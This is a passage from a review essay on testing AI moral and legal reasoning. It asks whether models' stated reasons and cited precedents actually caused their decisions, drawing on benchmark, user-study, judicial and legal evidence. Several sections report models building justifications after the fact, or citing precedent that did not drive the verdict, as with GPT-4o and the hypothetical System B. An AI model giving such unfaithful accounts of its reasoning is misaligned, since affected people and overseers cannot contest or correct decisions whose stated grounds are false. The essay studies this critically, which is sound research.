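The table applies this formula to the published values of β for the first skill, which is identifying relevant features. A dash means there was no significant difference from the human answers. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

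| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

This change is in the direction Kilov and colleagues predicted, but what they call a striking reversal occurred in two of the six models, and the differences are moderate. In the new scenarios, no model differed significantly from the human respondents in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

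The finding also bears on GenEth. People supply GenEth with the relevant features and their degrees, so it never has to identify those features itself, which is the task on which several models did worse. Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise their agreement figure by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might well work, but it would make the test easier in the way Kilov and colleagues criticise.

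Raters judged the philosophers no better than the ordinary respondents on any of the skills. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, but there are other possible explanations. The raters were members of the public, who may not recognise expert reasoning, and the researchers had picked the best human answers in both groups. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may also have influenced the raters.

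### Disputed marks

The results depend heavily on who writes the marking scheme. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers had written lists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. An automated judge checks a model's analysis against the list. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent, which looked like evidence that they reason poorly about morality. (Lazar is also one of the authors of the study by Kilov and colleagues.)

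Zhu and Lazar first gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing the list. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the human lists. They then checked all 11,450 human criteria against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers and not just one line of argument. They found that 44 per cent broke the rule, often by bundling several demands together. After rewriting those criteria, they marked the models' original analyses again:

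| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

The models' analyses had not changed, so the extra 18 points came entirely from the marking. RIET Lab reports a similar result for a benchmark on applying a stated moral principle, where a large share of the low scores came from the required output format and the task's framing.

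Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the pessimistic reading of MoReBench was premature, but their own figures also have weaknesses. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models tested. A small model also scores almost as well as the leading ones on the new criteria, which may therefore be too easy. In addition, a long list of considerations will cover most of a shorter one. The models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the human lists, even on the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have most to add.

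A marker will reward an analysis that lists every relevant consideration, but the list does not show which of them decided the matter. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Most other work has the same gap. In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), Snoswell and colleagues found that tests of models' justifications typically look for inconsistencies or invented facts, or collect subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

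### Different reasons before and after the choice

Researchers can examine that link by changing when the model gives its reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained their choice afterward in the other.

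Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Some were consequentialist, meaning that they appealed to outcomes, such as saving the most lives. Others were deontological, meaning that they appealed to duties, rights or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. The researchers scored the balance, giving more weight to the reasons that the sorting model ranked first:

balance = (consequentialist − deontological) ÷ (consequentialist + deontological + other)

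A score of +1 means that all the reasons are consequentialist, and −1 means that they are all deontological. If the first-ranked reason is consequentialist with a weight of 1, and the second is deontological with a weight of ½, the score is (1 − ½) ÷ (1 + ½), or about 0.33.

| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance of reasons | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Share of choices that save the larger group | 79% | 64% |

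Models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing, and more consequentialist ones when they explained the choice afterwards. Models that chose first saved the larger group less often, even though their explanations referred more to outcomes. This is possible because saving one doctor instead of five criminals can also be defended on consequentialist grounds, since the doctor may help others. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first may follow associations with the kinds of people involved, and then construct a consequentialist justification.

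They also found that the reasons given first better predicted how often a model saved the larger group, and they take this to suggest that such reasoning is more faithful. This evidence is indirect, because the correlations compare whole models and cannot show that a given reason produced a given choice. The models also made different choices in the two conditions, which would change their explanations even if every explanation were honest. But the experiment shows a limit of expert grading. An ethicist could find both sets of reasons respectable, and could not tell from the text that the order of the question had helped determine which set appeared.

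*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the justifications 13 models gave with the choices they made in six classic dilemmas. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to abstract universal principles. Of more than 600 responses, 86 per cent gave justifications at the two highest stages, compared with about 20 per cent of human reasoning. Unlike people, the models also reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma.

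Most models' justifications broadly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave a high-stage justification for a choice more typical of a lower stage, which Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. It was greatest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning.

Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action at almost any stage, so assigning a stage to a choice is questionable. Even if one accepts the method, a mismatch between the stage of the choice and the stage of the stated reasons suggests that those reasons did not produce the choice, but a match does not show that they did, because a system that generates its justifications afterwards will naturally generate ones that fit.

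### When the right answer is known

Expert opinion is a substitute for knowing the correct answer. Some researchers avoid needing it by constructing situations in which they know the answer, or the rule behind it, from the start.

Libert and colleagues did this with three simulated jobs for AI agents. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act at once to prevent a spill. Either choice is defensible. The researchers then add a fact that settles the question, such as a manager's permission to intervene, so that everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge allow it. A competent agent should choose that option. The researchers also reword each situation in five ways that change nothing morally relevant, and raise the stakes in five steps.

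Nine leading models were each tested in 3,500 trials per job. None behaved coherently in all three jobs, and rewording alone could change how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. An expert who saw only one wording might agree with the model almost every time, while an expert who saw another might almost never agree. But passing these tests would not show that the stated reasons are faithful, because System B, with its fixed limit, would have been perfectly stable while citing precedents it never used.

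A known rule allows a closer check on what a system has learned. Suppose a housing grant has six conditions, including limits on income and on savings. A researcher generates artificial applications, half of which meet all six conditions. In the other half, each possible combination of failed conditions is equally common, and there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 of them. A network trains on these applications and learns five of the conditions but ignores savings. It then makes a mistake only when an applicant fails on savings alone, so its accuracy on similar applications is:

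1 − (½ × 1/63) = 99.2 per cent

An expert who applied the law correctly would agree with this network on more than 99 of every 100 applications. But if the researcher tests it on applicants who fail only the savings condition, it gets every one of them wrong. Steging, Renooij and Verheij have studied neural networks trained on artificial legal data, where this kind of test is possible because the rules are known. The test requires the complete rule, so it is hard to apply to ethics or to disputes governed by precedent. Finding the error also depends partly on chance, since a researcher has to think of testing each condition separately.

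### What experts can vouch for

If outside experts agree with a system on cases it did not train on, and still agree when those cases are reworded, there is good reason to expect sound verdicts in similar cases. If the experts also approve of the reasons and precedents it gives, its decisions are defensible. That is enough for those who hold that a sound precedent justifies a decision however it was reached.

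Faithfulness needs a separate test because experts who grade an explanation see only its text. They would have to give Systems A and B the same grade, and using more experts or better ones would not change this.

The housing grant shows that an expert can agree with an explanation that doesn't give the network's actual reason. Suppose the network refuses an applicant whose income and savings are both too high. A language model attached to the network explains that the savings exceed the limit and cites an earlier refusal on the same ground. An expert would not object, because the refusal is lawful, the reason is correct and the precedent fits. But if someone lowers the applicant's income to an acceptable level and leaves the savings alone, the network approves the grant, although the stated reason and the precedent still require a refusal. Where nobody has written down the full rule, researchers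 can still change the cited precedent or its label, as in the experiments on refunds, and check whether the decision changes accordingly.

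## Whether seeing the cited cases helps people judge a decision

Most people who see a cited case need to know whether to accept the decision, challenge it or correct it. Researchers have seldom tested whether cases help with this. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests in their review of twin systems. The existing experiments seem to contradict one another, partly because some measured whether people liked the explanation or thought the decision fair, while others measured whether people could predict the system's decisions or catch its mistakes.

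### Fairness ratings

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented situations in which a computer turned someone down for something such as a loan or a promotion. In one, an insurer refuses Sarah, who is 35, its cheapest premium. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a 38-year-old customer with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. The other explanations gave how much each fact counted, what would have to change for a different outcome, or how people in the same demographic groups had fared.

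In an online experiment, 325 people each saw only one of these styles or no explanation, and the style made little difference. Another 65 people saw all four styles side by side. They rated the case-based style lower on whether the factors were appropriate and the process was fair, most consistently in comparison with the style that said what would have to change for a different decision. For loans, they were also less inclined to think the applicant deserved the refusal when the explanation was case-based.

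Interviews with 19 people suggest a reason for the low ratings. One interviewee objected that one person's bad performance did not mean a similar person would also perform badly. This interviewee understood the explanation but rejected the reasoning it described, so a low rating does not necessarily mean that the explanation failed. Binns and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether the explanations were faithful, and no real system had made the decisions.

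In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues used a real classifier that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each of 160 online workers judged six predictions, all explained in the same style. The case-based style usually gave a percentage, for example that 60% of the ten people in the training data who were identical to the defendant had reoffended. Participants rated this style slightly less fair than the two styles that described the classifier as a whole, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

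Participants rated predictions as less fair if they would have been different for a defendant of another race. This gap seemed wider when participants saw cases than when they saw a general list of the classifier's weights, although this difference was also marginal (p = 0.07). The defendants whose predictions depended on race were all borderline, so the percentage of people with identical profiles who had the predicted outcome was often low. This made a low fairness rating a sensible reaction to the cases.

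### A program that really decides from the nearest case

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested explanations from a program that works like System A. The program predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It compares that person with 85 recorded drinkers on sex, build, amount drunk, meal and length of stay, then predicts the same result as the most similar drinker had.

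The analysis covered 89 people, who each saw 12 predictions. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation was good for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the program in future. Average ratings were above the midpoint for every way of presenting the case. Adding a table or a short text about the similarities made no significant difference. Adding the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit lowered all three ratings.

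That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge explanations by ratings. A reader who sees one similar drinker over the limit and another under it has reason to doubt the prediction, and should be less convinced. An earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which included hospital admissions, found that such counterexamples were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

About half of the Indiana predictions were wrong, though nobody told the participants this. Correctness affected the ratings, and Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions probably scored lower, but they don't claim that they did. No group saw predictions without a case, so the study shows that people liked the cases but not that the cases helped. An older experiment by Cunningham and colleagues on the same task compared cases with rules, and people found the cases much more convincing.

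### Errors that look more correct

Convincing examples are a drawback when the system is wrong. Kenny, Quinn and Keane showed people 30 classifications by a network that reads handwritten digits, six of them wrong. Some people also saw the three most similar training images, as found by a second system paired with the network. In one error, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the images showed zeros that looked like sixes. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that people who saw such images considered the errors "less incorrect" than people who did not.

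Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, repeated the test in two experiments with 349 people in all. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a classification was correct.

| Classifications | With similar training images | With unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, first experiment (165 people) | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Right, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |
| Wrong, second experiment (184 people) | 1.40 | 1.24 |

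The effect is small, and people still recognised the errors. Ford and colleagues suggest that the images make an error look more correct because they show the network working consistently. If so, participants learned something true about the network, but this made them slightly worse at judging its answer. The images did not affect overall trust, which depended on how many errors people saw.

Anyone can tell a 6 from a 0, but people who cannot check an answer themselves are more exposed to a system's mistakes. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) found this in *Evaluating XAI*, which tested advice on insulin doses. Healthy participants imagined that they had diabetes and decided whether to follow a system's advice. Some explanations stated the system's rule. Others described two past days, one when the same advice had been right and one when different advice had been right. For example,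 the explanation for advising a lower dose at 8 degrees might be that a lower dose had been right at 7 degrees and a normal dose at 31.

Van der Waa and colleagues measured understanding, persuasion and performance separately, so they could tell whether an explanation persuaded people without helping them understand the system. Rules and examples both seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. Only the rules helped people understand the system, and only a little.

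### Dodge's case against cases

Jonathan Dodge, who led the study of reoffending predictions, later argued in *Position* (2022) that designers should not explain decisions by citing cases unless the system decides by nearest neighbours or a similar method. He gives four reasons, starting with the claim that users dislike such explanations.

The evidence that people dislike case-based explanations is weaker than it sounds. Binns and colleagues found this dislike mainly when people could compare styles of explanation, and in Dodge's study it was marginal. Ford and colleagues add that Dodge's study summarised cases as percentages, while most studies show individual cases. The Indiana participants, who saw individual drinkers, responded well. Even if people do dislike these explanations, the explanations may still be accurate.

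Dodge's more basic objection is that programs measure similarity as distance, even though the same distance can mean different things. A small difference can reverse the decision near the line between approval and refusal but changes nothing far from it. Missing facts make the problem worse. Sarah and Claire might look much less alike if the insurer knew how much each drank. The feature weights in a twin system address part of the problem, but they cannot account for a fact that nobody recorded. Dodge grants that missing facts probably harm every kind of explanation, but thinks they harm case-based explanations most because those rely on distance.

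The third objection is that cases are weak evidence for a strong claim. For 16 per cent of the test data in the reoffending study, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome. The explanation could therefore show a defendant who was predicted to reoffend that most people like them had not. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting and says that they arise because the classifier does not decide by comparing cases. In an earlier talk, Dodge told designers who imply that it does, "you are lying to people".

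A self-refuting explanation fails as a report of how the classifier decided, but the defendant would still want it because it gives them grounds to contest the prediction. If a program does decide from the nearest cases, disagreement among those cases accurately shows how weak the basis for its decision was. Dodge accepts that cases are a sound explanation for such programs, but infers from a 2021 survey that these programs are rare, with a share of at most 3.3 per cent.

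Developers can show training cases only if they still have access to them and are allowed to disclose them. Even an anonymous record can identify someone through a combination of details such as birth date, race and location. These restrictions are a serious limit in medicine and lending. They matter less for published court judgments, and Peters and colleagues partly avoided them by citing a classifier's own earlier predictions.

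One alternative that Dodge considers better is to explain what would have to change for a different outcome. A single case cannot show this, though a pair of cases on either side of the decision boundary comes closer. However, the Indiana participants rated the paired format lowest.

### Showing what the differences are worth

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the distance between cases meaningful. Estate agents value a house by starting from the price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference. The paper's method does the same, but takes the adjustments from the AI model. It moves from the past house to the new one in small steps, usually changing one feature at a time, and estimates how the model's valuation changes along the way.

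| Change to the past house | Effect on price |
|---|---|
| Living area falls from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition rises from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to downtown falls from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |

The result is about $571,000. The last step looks suspicious, because 0.05 miles is only about 80 metres. Either the model has learned something odd or the method has described the model incorrectly. A buyer who saw only the $600,000 sale could not have questioned that step.

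In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or software developers' salaries from one to four past examples. Those who saw the step-by-step adjustments made significantly more accurate estimates, and gave narrower ranges, than those who saw the examples alone or with simpler calculations. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between the groups, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

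Their smaller study with 25 students shows how past cases can expose a model's mistakes. The display showed the model's estimate for each past house next to the actual price. One participant noticed that all of these estimates were too low, and so chose a higher price than the model's for the new house. This kind of check works whether or not the model used the past houses, because they show how accurate it has been. Another participant found the adjustments convincing after a few examples and then felt too lazy to open the details.

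### Cases the system used and cases it did not

No published experiment appears to have compared showing people a case that a system used with showing them an equally similar one that it did not use. The closest is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

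Citations raised participants' trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked reported less trust, perhaps because they were already doubtful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar pattern. People who used the underlying evidence felt less reliant on the AI, while people who used its explanations felt more reliant on it.

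Ding and colleagues compared relevant sources with irrelevant ones. They found the relevant pages by a web search after the chatbot had answered, so the chatbot had used neither kind. The digit experiments likewise compared similar images with unrelated ones. The Indiana study varied how the program collected the facts (all at once or question by question) and how it presented the case, but every version showed the case the program had used.

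The Indiana program would suit the missing experiment because the program's designers know which record it copied. One group would see that record, and another would see the record of a different drinker who had the same result and looks just as similar to a human reader. Both groups would rate the explanation, predict the program's answer after the facts change, and decide whether to overrule the program. The prediction task follows *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

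Both groups should give about the same ratings, since nothing on the screen distinguishes the two records, so a reader's satisfaction cannot show that a citation is faithful. The groups should differ when the copied record contains a mistake. Suppose someone entered the wrong label for P, the case that System A copied. A reader who sees P may notice the error and know that the decision rests on it, but a reader who sees R finds a sound precedent and has no reason to object.

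Even then, the reader has to be able to compare the cases. The Indiana participants could easily compare two evenings in a pub, which may be why a table of similarities added so little. Comparing house prices was harder, and people did better once they could see what each difference was worth. ProtoViT used a car headlight to classify a seabird, so citing the headlight is faithful, but a birdwatcher could not use it to check the answer.

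## What is asked of human judges and what the law asks of machines

Judges also cite precedents, but they don't have to decide the case again with one of the precedents removed. If lawyers accept these citations without proof that the precedent influenced the decision, demanding such proof of a machine holds it to a stricter standard. Researchers have tried to find out whether judges would pass the test by giving many judges the same appeal and changing the precedent for some of them.

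### What moved the judges

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal modelled on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding an army that committed atrocities. The deciding question was whether the law required the officer's help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The judges had the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

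Some judges received an earlier decision holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received one holding that it was necessary. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character. Any one of these opinions could be an honest account, so the mismatch can be seen only by comparing the whole group's reasons with its decisions.

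The experiment was small, and the judges were free to reject the precedent. Three judges voted to reverse although their reasons supported upholding, which may have been a slip. Remorse was also arguably somewhat relevant, as evidence of what the officer had intended.

Later experiments support only half of the result. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on a war crimes appeal and again found no effect of precedent. A review by Holste and Spamann (2023), *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, calls the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak", though few studies have tested it directly.

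### GPT-4o hears the same appeal

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. They compared its decisions with those of 31 judges from the original experiment and of 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested for *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). The first four columns of figures show the approximate share of convictions upheld, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

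| Who decided | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant | Reasons that mention precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% | 61% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% | 63% |

GPT-4o's decisions followed the precedent, and the small difference between the two defendants could be chance. The model also mentioned precedent in nearly every opinion. On this evidence, its reasons look more faithful than the judges'.

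The 99 per cent figure is weaker than it seems, however. Posner and Saran counted an opinion if it used the word "precedent" or named one of the two earlier cases, so an opinion that mentioned a precedent only to set it aside would also count. GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal. It also wrote more than the judges, averaging 145 words to their 93, and the gap in mentions narrows once one allows for length.

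When Posner and Saran changed the instructions, GPT-4o's reasons no longer matched its decisions. In one version they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared, even though GPT-4o cited precedent in 89 per cent of its opinions. In another version they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The defendant's character then affected its verdicts, but like the judges, it never mentioned character in its reasons.

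A third variation comes closest to post-rationalisation. Posner and Saran used the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for upholding the conviction, a combination in which GPT-4o had upheld the conviction every time. When they told it to decide according to each of five legal philosophies, it still always upheld the conviction, but its reasons changed. As a formalist, someone who thinks judges should simply apply the law, it gave legalistic reasons. When told to look beyond legal doctrine, it explained why the same result was good policy.

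Unlike GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout was influenced by sympathy, and GPT-4.1 followed the precedent at one randomness setting but went against it at another. The agreement between GPT-4o's reasons and its decisions was observed in one model with one set of instructions, so anyone who wanted to rely on it with another model or other instructions would have to test it again.

### A perfect score on a car accident

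*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the car accident experiment with GPT-5. In the case, a court has found that an injured passenger suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Nebraska law would allow all of it as damages, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both parties live.

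GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent of the judges. Moving the accident or the court changed its verdict whenever the law required it, and making a party more sympathetic never changed it. These results are better evidence that GPT-5 relied on the law than any count of citations.

This still doesn't show which text GPT-5 relied on. When the court moved from Wyoming to South Dakota, the briefs changed too, so GPT-5 could have taken its answer from a brief and cited the case that the brief discussed. The problem was also designed to have a definite answer, whereas a dispute with precedents on both sides gives a model much more room to choose a result first and then find a case to cite for it.

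Posner and Saran find a pattern in the judges' 52 per cent, although the figure looks like guesswork. Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, although the law required it in 46 per cent of their cases. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's fixed rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Perhaps the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, and awarded it where the law seemed to leave room. Posner and Saran therefore hesitate to call every departure from the law an error, particularly under South Dakota's standard, which arguably allows some discretion.

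### Opinions as rationalisations

The legal realists, a movement of American lawyers in the early twentieth century, held that policy views and psychological quirks influence judges, so the traditional picture of judges applying rules to facts is misleading. In 1929 the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson described reaching decisions by a hunch. On his account, the judge works out the reasoning in the opinion afterwards, to justify the hunch to himself and to everyone else.

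A judge can write a rationalisation in this sense without lying. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, draws on psychological research to explain how. Once a judge leans towards a conclusion, the evidence for it starts to look stronger and the rest weaker, until a close case seems obvious. The judge then sincerely reports that the evidence was decisive. Asking judges to be more honest would not help much, because introspection doesn't show them what produced their conclusion.

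Realists can also defend the practice. A judge who departs from a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing something the legal system needs, and the formal opinion limits the departure. On this view, a machine that always followed the rule would be worse than a judge. But the defence becomes uncomfortable when applied to a machine. Posner and Saran point out that an AI judge that fully imitated human judges would decide on realist grounds and give formalist reasons, so its reasons would not explain how it decides. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

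### Is there a double standard?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who worry about opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify what they do by citing their beliefs and aims, and nobody expects an account of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give explanations at the same level, and that some proposed regulations would require more than is necessary or useful.

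This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of a network's weights, but it does less to excuse an unfaithful citation. "I upheld the conviction because the precedent required it" is the kind of explanation people give one another, and it is false if the judge would have reversed the conviction of a more likeable defendant. One can accept explanations in terms of reasons and still want them to be the reasons that led to the decision.

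Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is justified in some situations, and named automated transport as an area where this matters. There are also practical reasons for a double standard when decisions rest on precedent. Researchers can run a model again with a different precedent, but they cannot make a judge forget a case and decide it afresh. A single model may also decide thousands of disputes, so a hidden influence could push all of them the same way, whereas biases vary from judge to judge.

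Another reply is that judges need no such test because the courts constrain them whatever their motives. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that judging is legitimate only if the parties, through appeal courts, and the public can scrutinise every step. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, write that having to give written reasons and answer for them is also expected to make judges think harder and keep closer to the law. They also note that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons.

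Judges in the laboratory faced neither an appeal nor publication, which may be why they followed precedent so little. In a real court, these safeguards work better when the precedents force one outcome, because a judge who prefers the other side will struggle to write an opinion that survives an appeal. But in the war crimes appeal, judges could write a respectable opinion for either side. An appeal court reading the opinions one by one would have found reasoned discussions of specific direction and no sign that the defendant's character had affected the decisions.

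The reply therefore supports treating judges' opinions as justifications, but not as accounts of what caused their decisions. It also applies equally to machines, because a court could publish a model's reasons and allow appeals against them. Anyone who thinks these safeguards are enough for a judge but not for a machine needs a further argument, such as the ones about scale and testing.

### What an automated decision owes the person it affects

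European law already requires more of automated decisions. The leading ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22), concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The information the agency then gave her as an explanation, including a score, contradicted the decision by showing that her credit standing was very good.

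The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Because of the word "actually", a sound reason that the agency could have used but did not would not satisfy this right, and presumably neither would a well-chosen precedent that a separate program found afterwards.

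An ordinary person must also be able to follow the explanation. The Court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to reporting the outcome of an intervention.

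CK also wanted to check what the agency told her. An expert in the Austrian proceedings proposed giving her a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these past cases to test the explanation. If people with similar data had much better scores, the stated procedure had to be incomplete. But the list would contain other people's data, and the agency also claimed a trade secret. The Court held that the agency must submit disputed information of this kind to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

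This right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably wouldn't cover a decision by a judge who reads a model's draft and then makes up their own mind. The EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions by high-risk systems. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* classifies AI used in the legal context as high-risk.

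### Refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is older than modern AI. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

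The sample forms that come with the regulation list common reasons, but a lender breaches the regulation if it ticks one that is only close to its actual reason, even if any reader would find it plausible. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it did not use.

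The American lending rules apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The bank clerk who refused a loan out of dislike would break them by giving the missed payment as the reason. The stricter standard therefore follows from the lender's role. Only the European right is specific to automated decisions.

A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can be accurate but not very informative. Citing only a similar applicant whom the lender had refused before would also be risky, since that names no factor. In 2022 the Bureau stated explicitly that the duty to give reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains, and a 2026 rule that changed other parts of the regulation left it in place.

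### Accurate for what purpose?

Both bodies of law require an accurate account, but neither settles exactly what the account must be accurate about. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness itself has this gap. A notice that names "high use of existing credit" might mean that the refusal depended on this factor, or that the factor was among the largest contributors to a bad score. Anyone testing the notice has to choose which claim it makes, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the disclosure should guide these choices.

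They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved profile, divides the difference in score among the factors using a version of the Shapley value, and names the factors with the largest shares. In the following example, higher scores are worse, and a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 points only when both are present.

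| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Improvement if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent enquiries. But suppose the figure for use of credit is wrong because of a clerical error. Correcting it would improve the score by 4 points, more than either of the listed factors could, yet the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

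Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their grounds are less likely to have bad ones. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct mistakes, and this second aim counts against the bank's ranking. But lenders shouldn't necessarily rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because that method misses faults when each is enough by itself to bring the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice between the rankings open.

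They are more definite that a notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, so the profile used for comparison should lie close to the line between refusal and approval. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a much stronger profile, which was at a favourable level on every measure. An applicant who compared themselves with it might work on a weakness that did not contribute to the refusal.

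Citations of precedent have the same ambiguity. System A, for example, copied P but had R as a backup. Someone checking the records for errors needs to know about P. A lawyer who plans to argue that P should not count also needs to know about R. An official looking for discrimination would learn little from either name, and needs to know which facts about a person were used to calculate the distance that made P the nearest case.
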